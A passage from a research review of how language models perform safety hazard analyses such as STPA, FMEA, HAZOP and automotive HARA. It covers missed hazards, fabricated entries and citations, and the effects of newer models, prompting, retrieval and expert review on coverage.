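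Newer models also struggle to combine a malfunction with the driving conditions. In Wu and colleagues' 2026 test of nine models, they often identified the malfunction but left out road curvature, slippery surfaces, poor visibility or the surrounding traffic. The input had fields for road layout, weather, visibility and traffic, so missing information cannot explain all of these omissions. The test did not measure whether the models could list hazards from scratch, because it supplied the malfunction and the driving situation.

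The models did worse at rating controllability, which is how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. This depends on speed, distance, road conditions and reaction time together. The best model's F1, averaged over the rating categories, was 0.216 out of 1. A simple rule based on a driver's presence and the other road user's distance beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

If a model lists a hazard but rates it wrongly, the hazard may get no more attention than one the model never listed. In 14.9% of the cases where engineers had required special safety measures, the models' ratings implied that none were needed. When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%.

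### Local practice

A description of a machine may not cover how a particular hospital or factory uses it. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* (Sarchosoglou, Genitsarios and colleagues, 2026) presents i-SART, which combines a database of failure modes with a chatbot. The database merges ten expert analyses into 419 distinct entries. During the trial, users submitted 14 failure modes, several of which were not in the database. One was booking a patient for external radiotherapy on the same day as brachytherapy, which places a radiation source inside the body.

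Those gaps were in human analyses, so they are only indirect evidence about models. But a model that learned radiotherapy's failure modes from published analyses would probably have similar gaps.

Local practice also affects how serious a failure is. In Nair and colleagues' study, the South African users saw little risk of the planning software misinterpreting a body structure because of its name, since most staff at their centres were proficient in English and knew the software's terms. A clinic that works in another language might rate this risk higher, and a model cannot account for this unless someone tells it where the software will be used.

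### Conditions of the whole system

A model that starts its analysis with parts that can fail may miss hazards that don't require a failure, as ChatGPT probably did in Thomas's satellite test. One of the experts who reviewed GPT-4's analysis of the steering function gave an example by asking whether the analysis had covered unwanted steering during a sharp turn, which could make the car unstable. To find this hazard, an analyst has to think about how the whole car moves as well as how the steering function can go wrong.

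Some omissions fit none of the four causes. ChatGPT failed to list "the brakes do not come on" for an emergency brake, although identifying that failure required no obscure fact or complicated reasoning. Clegg and colleagues also found that GPT-4 sometimes gave a minimal, "lazy" analysis and had to be told again to follow its instructions. In such cases, the model may have stopped too early.

### Can reviewers tell what is missing?

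Nouri and colleagues asked nine safety experts from three companies to review 20 hazardous events from GPT-4's analysis. The experts had more than ten years' experience on average and did not know whether a person or an AI had written the analysis. They made 71 comments, a few of which were outside the study's scope.

One expert found it "difficult to determine completeness" and asked whether the analysts had used a systematic approach. After learning that GPT-4 had written the analysis, the same expert said that identifying scenarios was "more like a craft" and that there was no systematic way to do it. A human team would have had the same difficulty, so the criticism isn't specific to GPT-4.

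One reviewer said the scenarios were so detailed that they excluded many others. Too much detail can also make a danger seem rarer than it is, because a pedestrian crossing one particular kind of junction in the rain is less common than a person in the road. Another reviewer suggested replacing "pedestrian" with "vulnerable road user", which also covers cyclists.

The reviewers saw only the 20 events that GPT-4 had chosen as representative of a longer list. The entry numbers in the comments go up to 196, so if the numbering was continuous, the reviewers saw at most about a tenth of the list. Nouri and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have found some of the scenarios the reviewers said were missing, but left them out of the selection.

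A later round used the company's own GPT-4 service and an unpublished car function that a team of engineers had already analysed. Four members of the team tried the tool and generally considered its safety requirements well structured, though some were irrelevant or did not fully cover the hazard. The paper does not count how many of the team's hazards GPT-4 found.

In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Seldon (2025) similarly compared model-written safety documents with those of experienced engineers for relevance, completeness and compliance with safety principles. The abstract includes no scores. In it, Seldon recommends models as a supplement to human expertise that can improve documentation, traceability and knowledge transfer. These benefits are useful but different from finding hazards.

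### Tests against real accidents

A stronger test would be to give a model a description of a system as it was before an accident, then check whether the model's analysis included what went wrong. The accident would have to be more recent than the model's training data, or the model could repeat the investigators' findings. Nobody seems to have published such a test for HAZOP, STPA or FMEA.

The closest study is Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues' *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026). In their software, the user picks an outcome, such as a damaged aircraft, and a language model writes a scenario that could lead to it. The researchers compared each scenario with the most similar report in a held-out set from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and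 others.

This comparison shows whether the scenarios resemble real events, but not how many real events they cover. A model could score well by writing a hundred versions of one common incident. To measure recall, the researchers would have to start with each real report and look for a matching scenario. The reports are also public, so a model's training data may include some of them even though the researchers held them back.

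The software also gives each scenario a plausibility score, based on how many of its combinations of causes have already occurred with the same outcome. The score helps filter out nonsense, but a real danger with no precedent would also score low.

In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, four models used written reports to explain the causes of radiotherapy incidents. Medical physicists rated the explanations favourably, although some contained fabrications. Explaining an incident is easier than predicting it, because the report already describes what went wrong.

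### Four kinds of fabrication

Fabricated entries can be sorted by what is wrong with them:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| A part or feature that isn't there | GPT-4's analysis of the steering function relied on a "max allowed speed" that nobody had defined |
| Impossible physics | The same analysis described a truck as approaching from the left, then as a stationary object |
| A hazard outside the system's scope | A model warned about MRI scans in radiotherapy software that does not support them |
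| Invented evidence | i-SART's chatbot cited the wrong sections of a safety guideline |

A model that invents a speed limit may underestimate how badly a crash could hurt someone. One of Nouri and colleagues' reviewers pointed out that even a real limit might count as a safety mechanism, which a HARA is supposed to leave out. On a different entry, another reviewer questioned the severity rating because the car could be travelling at 130 km/h.

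A physically impossible claim can also hide a danger. In Diemert and Weber's test, for example, ChatGPT claimed that the heater's inflow valve did not affect the temperature of the outgoing water. A hazard that is out of scope for one system may be real in another. Nair and colleagues rejected 44 candidates, including the MRI warning, which would be reasonable for software that accepts MRI scans.

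Researchers rarely count each kind of invalid scenario separately. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, at least 63% of every model's scenarios were invalid, but the abstract does not give separate figures for impossible, irrelevant and merely badly worded scenarios.

### Good advice with false references

The test of i-SART's chatbot shows that a model can give sensible advice alongside invented evidence. The chatbot uses GPT-4o and is instructed to prioritize TG-100, an American guideline on applying FMEA to radiotherapy. It can also draw on a curated collection of guidelines and incident reports.

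Sarchosoglou and colleagues tried about 20 prompts to find common errors and improve the instructions. They then selected seven for detailed review, four about reducing a risk and three about past incidents. Each of the seven answers contained plausible advice and at least one fabrication.

In one case, the researchers asked how to prevent staff from failing to report a patient's pacemaker. The chatbot recommended standard intake forms, a checklist, an alert in the electronic record, better communication and staff training. The advice was reasonable, but the chatbot's citations to sections of TG-100 were wrong or too specific, and it attributed details to the guideline that the guideline does not contain. In other answers, it embellished its accounts of incidents.

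The researchers chose the seven cases themselves and judged each answer as a whole, so a single false reference was enough to count against it. The seven-out-of-seven result is good evidence that fabrications were common, but it does not show what share of the chatbot's statements were false. The researchers also named the failure in the prompts about reducing risk, so those prompts did not test whether the chatbot could find one.

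In a survey of 51 radiotherapy professionals, the chatbot's median rating for effectiveness was 4 out of 5, though some respondents asked for better links to sources. They were not rating the same seven answers, but a high user rating still does not guarantee that the references are correct.

According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, hazard analysis tools are known to cite standards that do not apply or do not exist. Topcu and colleagues found the formatting and wording of baseless numbers particularly misleading. A team might question a model's opinion but accept the same statement if it appears to come from a guideline.

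### Which error costs more?

A fabricated hazard appears on the list, so a reviewer can usually reject it in a few minutes. Suppose one model lists 30 entries, of which 24 are valid, and another lists 60, of which 32 are valid. If each entry takes three minutes to check, the longer list takes an extra 90 minutes and yields eight more valid hazards, or about one every 11 minutes. Most safety teams would probably accept the extra work.

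One of the engineers who tried Nouri and colleagues' tool made the same argument, saying that more options were "better than giving less answers with the risk of missing some". The researchers left the filtering to people because they did not trust GPT-4 to remove only the irrelevant entries. But a tired reviewer may start approving bad entries or rejecting good ones.

Missed hazards are hard to catch because the reviewer has nothing to check. An engineer would notice that GPT-4's fault tree left out the emergency brake only if they already knew the aircraft had one. Clegg and colleagues found that correcting the model worked well if the user was confident in their own understanding of the system, but that the model's analysis would otherwise be difficult to trust.

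Some fabrications are as dangerous as omissions because they make a real hazard look harmless. An invented speed limit can lower a severity rating, and a wrong AND gate can make a likely failure look almost impossible. Reviewers should therefore check the model's reasons for dismissing a hazard at least as carefully as the hazards it lists.

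## Do newer models, better prompts, reference documents or expert review improve the results?

Most of the models in these studies are far behind the strongest ones available in December 2026. The table shows which models some of the main studies tested and how the researchers judged the output:

| Study | Task | Models | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diemert and Weber | One STPA step | ChatGPT, January 2023 | Two analysts coded the answers |
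| Raeisdanaei and colleagues | STPA | GPT-4o | People familiar with STPA coded the entries |
| Lee and colleagues | HAZOP | GPT-4o and three others | Comparison with an expert worksheet |
| Nair and colleagues | FMEA | Gemini 2.5 Pro and three others | Experts accepted or rejected each entry |
| *Who Analyses the Analyser?* | STPA | Claude Opus 4.8 and older models | A program searched for matching words |
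| Wu and colleagues | Car industry HARA | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and seven others | Comparison with expert answers |

The last two rows contain the most recent models. Nobody seems to have published expert scores for a HAZOP, STPA or FMEA produced by a model as new as these.

### Newer models

To measure how much a newer model helps, researchers have to give old and new models the same task and score them the same way. Collier and colleagues did this on a small scale and found that GPT-4 identified three more valid failure modes for whiteboards than ChatGPT 3.5 did, but this result comes from one very simple product.

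Wu and colleagues found that 2026 models still had trouble rating risks, but their test can't show progress over time because it included no older models. In a HARA, engineers rate how often a driving situation occurs, how severe the harm could be and how easily people could avoid it. A fixed table converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The lowest result, QM, calls for no special safety measures, and the others run from A to D, with D the most demanding.

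GPT-5.5 had the highest F1 for these levels, but its average over the categories was only 0.261 out of 1. Lighter models were not consistently worse. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.259, higher than the heavier V4 Pro at 0.208, and the smaller of two Qwen3.5 models also scored higher than the larger one.

One wrong rating can change the level. In one case, a car was slowing down at 40 km/h with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing 33 metres ahead. The model's ratings for frequency and severity matched the engineers', but it rated the situation as much harder to control, which changed the level from B to D. Controllability is a matter of judgement, so some of the disagreement may reflect these engineers' own habits, although every request included three solved examples. The test covered only one malfunction, unexpected drive force, so models might do better or worse on others.

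*Who Analyses the Analyser?* shows little gain from Claude Sonnet 4 to the newer Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 covered all eight of the paper's safety principles for AI tools, but so did two older models, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, under the same instructions. On a longer list of 21 general principles, Opus 4.8 matched 17, Sonnet 4 matched 16 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched 15. The GPT-4o pair covered only three of the eight safety principles, but its gap with Opus 4.8 reflects the weakness of the GPT-4o models more than progress since Sonnet 4.

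*From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025) tested a fairly recent model, Claude Opus 4.1, on human reliability analysis, and experts reviewed its work. In this related method, analysts look for ways that operators could fail to carry out a necessary action. The study used IDHEAS-ECA, a version from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Claude wrote and then analysed two accident scenarios in which a steam generator tube ruptures at a nuclear plant, one simple and one with several further failures. The researchers supplied no plant documents, so all the technical detail came from the model's training.

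The scenarios were coherent and included realistic alarms, procedures and time limits, though some pressure settings may have come from different plant designs. Two experts in IDHEAS-ECA then annotated the analysis and found many departures from the method:

- Claude skipped the required narrative, timeline and task analysis.
- It listed six operator failures, some of which analysts would normally combine. Cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure are one event in practice, because operators alternate between them.
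- It borrowed terms from other methods and gave some factors a "positive" rating that IDHEAS-ECA does not have.
- It named "dominant failure modes" before calculating any probabilities.

The experts wrote that the listed failures were "not incorrect" but at the wrong level of detail. The satellite trial in *Using ChatGPT for STPA* had a similar result, although ChatGPT had the handbook there. Hildebrandt and Arigi do not mention giving Claude the method's guidance, so some of its mistakes might have been easy to prevent. They also report no score and tested no other model, so their study provides useful examples but does not measure progress.

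### Better instructions

Asking models to write out their reasoning first, a common way to improve their answers, made the risk ratings worse in Wu and colleagues' test. The F1 scores for severity and controllability fell for all nine models. The models also became more likely to imply wrongly that no special measures were necessary. For level C, the highest in the data, the share of such errors rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

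This problem would not have been visible from accuracy alone, because accuracy rose for most models when they used written reasoning. For one Qwen3.5 model, the share of correct levels rose from 24% to 53%. QM is over-represented in the data, so a model that answers QM more often can get more cases right while overlooking more of the dangerous ones.

Written reasoning did help eight of the nine models estimate how quickly a car must respond to a fault. Some of these models also reason internally before answering, so the result concerns only the effect of asking for a written explanation. It doesn't show that models rate risks better when they think less.

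More specific instructions can also involve a trade-off. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, the prompt designed for STPA produced a higher percentage of correct entries than a generic prompt, but fewer correct entries in total.

The largest reported gain from instructions comes from *Who Analyses the Analyser?*. Its developers wrote 21 rules for the model, such as "do not invent standards", "consider all four types of unsafe control action" and "state your confidence". They then wrote 20 short STPA requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, ran each one three times under each of five sets of instructions, and graded the answers from 0 to 2:

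| Instructions | Average score | Fully safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | 10% |
| General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest | 1.05 | not given here |
| The 21 rules | 1.85 | 80% |

The rules clearly changed how the models answered. But the requests tested for invented citations, missing types of unsafe control action and overconfidence, the same faults the rules forbid. An answer could earn full marks and still miss the worst hazard in the system. The developers acknowledge that the scoring reflects their own idea of what is safe.

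### Automatic checks and voting

The same tool runs the automatic checks described earlier for faults such as vague wording and unverified standards. If any errors remain, the tool does not produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer records a reason for overriding it.

These checks should catch some fabrications, but they cannot establish whether a hazard is real or guarantee that every blank contains a proper answer. In one set of runs, DeepSeek V3 returned eight truncated answers, and the tool recorded those unsafe control actions as "not applicable". The tool also logged the failures, so an engineer could find them, but someone who read only the table might think the model had judged those commands harmless.

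The tool can also have several models analyse the same system and report where they disagree, which is a sensible way to direct an engineer's attention. If one model lists "the controller opens the valve too late" and another does not, the engineer has a specific entry to check. The developers measured how often the models' entries matched, but did not test whether matching entries were more likely to be valid. Two models can list the same made-up hazard, and the most useful entry may be a hazard that only one model lists.

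### Reference documents

Models can also use documents they did not see in training. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. In IBM's test, examples from similar equipment raised one model's recall of components, measured against expert work, from 8% to 57%.

Some researchers organise the documents as a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links. A graph might connect "battery module" to "electric shock", and "electric shock" to the standard that covers it. Software can follow these links to find information that a search for similar wording would miss.

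Alenjareghi, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly*, combined STPA and FMEA and compared four ways to generate the analysis:

1. **Keyword matching**, which gives more weight to rare words.
2. **Fine-tuning**, or further training a language model on examples of the task.
3. **Retrieval** of relevant text.
4. **Retrieval with a knowledge graph** built from safety standards.

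One study tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two small open models. GPT-4.1 with retrieval and a knowledge graph did best, with a hazard recall of 92%, a "compliance precision" of 97% and no safety violations. In a case study on dismantling electric car batteries, the system identified unsafe control actions and failure modes, and recommended safeguards.

The abstract gives no scores for the other arrangements, so it doesn't show how much the graph or the newer model added. The 92% would be impressive if the expected hazards came from an independent expert analysis, but if they came from the same standards as the graph, it would mainly show that the system could retrieve what its builders had put in. Complying with a standard is also different from finding the hazards of a particular workplace.

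The new system scored 68.3 on BLEU and 72.0 on ROUGE-L, well below the team's 2025 FMEA system. These text similarity scores don't help in judging progress, because the tasks and reference texts may well have differed.

*Knowledge graph enhanced retrieval-augmented generation for failure mode and effects analysis* tests whether a knowledge graph helps software find the FMEA data needed to answer a question. It measures retrieval and includes a user experience study. Good retrieval would save engineers time searching old worksheets, but the evaluation does not count new valid failure modes.

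A fuller description of the system may also help. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* compares analyses of the paper's own tool based on three descriptions, which have the same components but different amounts of detail. The analysis based on the 66-word description covered four of the eight safety principles, the one based on 227 words covered three, and the one based on 490 words covered all eight. The longest description also led to the most unsafe control actions being identified. However, the principles were easier to match when the description named the relevant features, so part of the gain may come from repeated vocabulary.

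### Traceability in medical devices

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would link every generated entry to its evidence and record the entry's assumptions, any doubts about it, and an expert's decision to accept, edit or reject it.

Suppose a manufacturer changes when an infusion pump sounds its alarm for a blocked tube. The system would retrieve the related requirements, old FMEA rows, test results and complaints. A model might then propose that a late alarm could leave a patient without enough medicine, and an expert would decide whether this was a new hazard or part of an existing one. This could be very useful for keeping an analysis up to date, a task that most studies of language models don't cover.

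The system is still a proposal, with no measured gain. The researchers plan to compare it with plain prompting and ordinary retrieval on at least two devices, using unpublished or newly built cases. They would measure how many of the experts' entries it finds, how many of its own entries are correct, and how long the review takes.

Their definition of success requires more relevant and better-supported entries, fewer duplicates and less work for experts, but it doesn't require the system to find more of the hazards that experts found. A system could meet it while missing more hazards than plain prompting does. Reviewers would also have to avoid treating a missing source as proof that an entry is wrong. The water heater's badly placed thermometer, for example, might not appear in any document, because nobody had noticed the problem.

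Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. Prompting was the main technique in 38, retrieval in 15, knowledge graphs in eight and fine-tuning in three. The other 26 were discussion papers without a full implementation. According to the review, many prompting studies reported that the models missed rare hazards and produced duplicate or generic entries.

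### Correction by an expert

Expert feedback can make the final analysis look excellent. *Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025) used ChatGPT to analyse motorised gates, autonomous transport vehicles, weaving machines and printing presses under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety. After rounds of expert feedback, the results fully matched the reference analyses in all four cases.

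This agreement reflects the work of the expert and ChatGPT together. Part of the task was to suggest a "required performance level", which is how reliable a safety function must be, on a five-level scale from a to e. Someone who knew nothing about machines could start with c and reach the right level in at most three guesses if told only "too high" or "too low". Similarly, if ChatGPT adds a hazard after an expert points out that it is missing, the expert is the one who found it.

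The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unconscious cues. Iyenghar uses the term for language models that give correct-looking answers without solving the problem. An expert's corrections could similarly lead the model to the answer.

ChatGPT also suggested scenarios that were not in the reference, which may be more useful than the perfect agreement. The average rating for time efficiency was 4.95 out of 5, but a timed comparison with experts working without ChatGPT would be stronger evidence.

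Reviewing a draft doesn't always bring it up to expert level. In the Fraunhofer test, the final list was less complete than the experts' own, even though the workflow included a review at each stage.

### Working separately and combining the lists

Another option is for an expert and a model to analyse the system without seeing each other's work. Suppose the system has 100 hazards, of which the expert finds 70 and the model finds 40. If the model is equally good at finding the hazards that the expert missed, it will find 40% of those 30, or 12:

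combined coverage = 1 − (1 − 0.70) × (1 − 0.40) = 82%

If they tend to miss the same hazards, the combined list will be shorter:

| Hazards the model finds among the expert's 30 misses | Combined coverage |
|---|---|
| 12 | 82% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 0 | 70% |

A model therefore adds to the expert's findings only if it finds hazards the expert missed, so a weak model can help more than a strong one. The result could also be higher than 82% if the model were especially good at finding the kinds of hazard that the expert overlooks.

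*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) responds to a laboratory safety benchmark whose creators considered models unsafe to use, partly because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour calculates that if a person and a model missed hazards independently, a person who finds 80% and a model that finds 70% would together find 94%. Under the same assumption, the model would raise coverage from 50% to 85% for a tired person.

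Radpour argues that the expert's and the model's errors should be largely independent because models don't get tired or become used to bad practice. This is plausible for lapses of attention, but less convincing when both rely on an incomplete drawing. The paper doesn't measure how often their errors coincide. Radpour also warns that the benefit shrinks when people defer to the model.

Deferring to the model can leave a team worse off than an expert working alone. In the example, suppose the expert reads the model's 40 hazards first and then finds only 21 of the other 60, half the 42 they would have found independently. The total would be 61 hazards, fewer than the 70 the expert would have found alone.

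### How a draft can narrow the search

Siddique calls this effect the "competence shadow" and describes four ways in which an AI draft might cause it. For each one, the paper assumes how much of the engineer's ability to find missing hazards remains:

- **Framing:** the draft's way of dividing up the system makes other kinds of failure harder to imagine (80% remains).
- **Attention:** the engineer spends most of the time checking the draft's entries (30%).
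- **Self-doubt:** the engineer drops some valid hazards because the AI did not list them (70%).
- **Time pressure:** managers shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes (60%).

Multiplying the four gives about 10%. Siddique assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards and an AI finds 65%. After reading the AI's draft, the engineer would find only 10% × 85%, or about 9%, of the hazards that the AI missed. Together they would find 65% + 9% × 35%, or about 68%, of all hazards.

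The paper compares this with three other ways of dividing the work:

| Division of work | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| The AI drafts, then an engineer reviews | 68% |
| The AI and three engineers work separately, then a lead analyst combines their lists | 88% |
| An engineer does the analysis, and the AI only formats, cross-references and documents it | 84% |
| An engineer does the analysis first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

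None of these percentages comes from an experiment. Siddique says the assumed values are illustrative and have not been measured in safety engineering. Siddique also estimated that reviewers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking, based on general research into how people use automation. This estimate matters because the attention effect alone accounts for 17 of the 27 points by which the four effects reduce the result.

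The comparison is also uneven because only the second arrangement has three engineers. With one engineer, Siddique's formula gives 84%, which is lower than the 85% the engineer would find alone. This is impossible, because the combined list contains everything the engineer found. The formula evidently treats shared blind spots inconsistently.

The first arrangement also includes a 40% cut in the engineer's time, but the calculation for the last one includes no cut. With the same cut, the last arrangement's result would fall from 90% to 67%, about the same as for reviewing a draft. Starting with the engineer therefore helps only if the engineer has enough time.

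In Siddique's formula, the effect of an AI tool depends partly on how capable it is, although Siddique concludes that it depends entirely on how people use it. If the AI found 90% of hazards on its own, an engineer reviewing its draft would end up with about 91%, more than the engineer would find alone. Siddique calculates that reviewing the draft matches working alone when the AI finds 74% of hazards, but the formula gives 84%. Nobody has measured what share of hazards current models find across a range of real systems.

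It is still sensible for engineers to write down their own hazards before they read the model's. Nair and colleagues' radiotherapy study came close to this, because experts had completed both earlier FMEAs before the models suggested anything that could have narrowed their search.

### Experiments with people

No published experiment seems to have compared Siddique's four arrangements in hazard analysis. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Radpour cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability.

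The closest controlled test concerns software requirements. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked 34 computer engineering students to look for flaws such as vague wording, contradictions and inconsistent numbers in the requirements for two simple video games. Each student inspected one game's requirements with ChatGPT (GPT-4o or GPT-4.1) and the other's without it.

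The students' F1 was about 8% higher without ChatGPT, and they took about the same time with or without it. The 95% intervals for the two averages overlapped, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Once students had found a flaw, ChatGPT made almost no difference to how well they judged whether it was harmful.

Broccia and colleagues suggest that the students relied on ChatGPT instead of reading the requirements closely. This would fit Siddique's account, but F1 also falls when people report flaws that aren't there, so the students might have searched just as carefully and accepted some bad suggestions. Finding unclear wording is also a different task from finding hazards, and experienced engineers might use ChatGPT more critically.

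The order in which students used ChatGPT seemed to matter too. After statistical adjustment, those who began without it improved by about 12% between the two sessions, compared with about 7% for those who began with it. If the same happens in safety engineering, new analysts who start with AI drafts may take longer to learn to spot the plausible mistakes that Thomas warned about.
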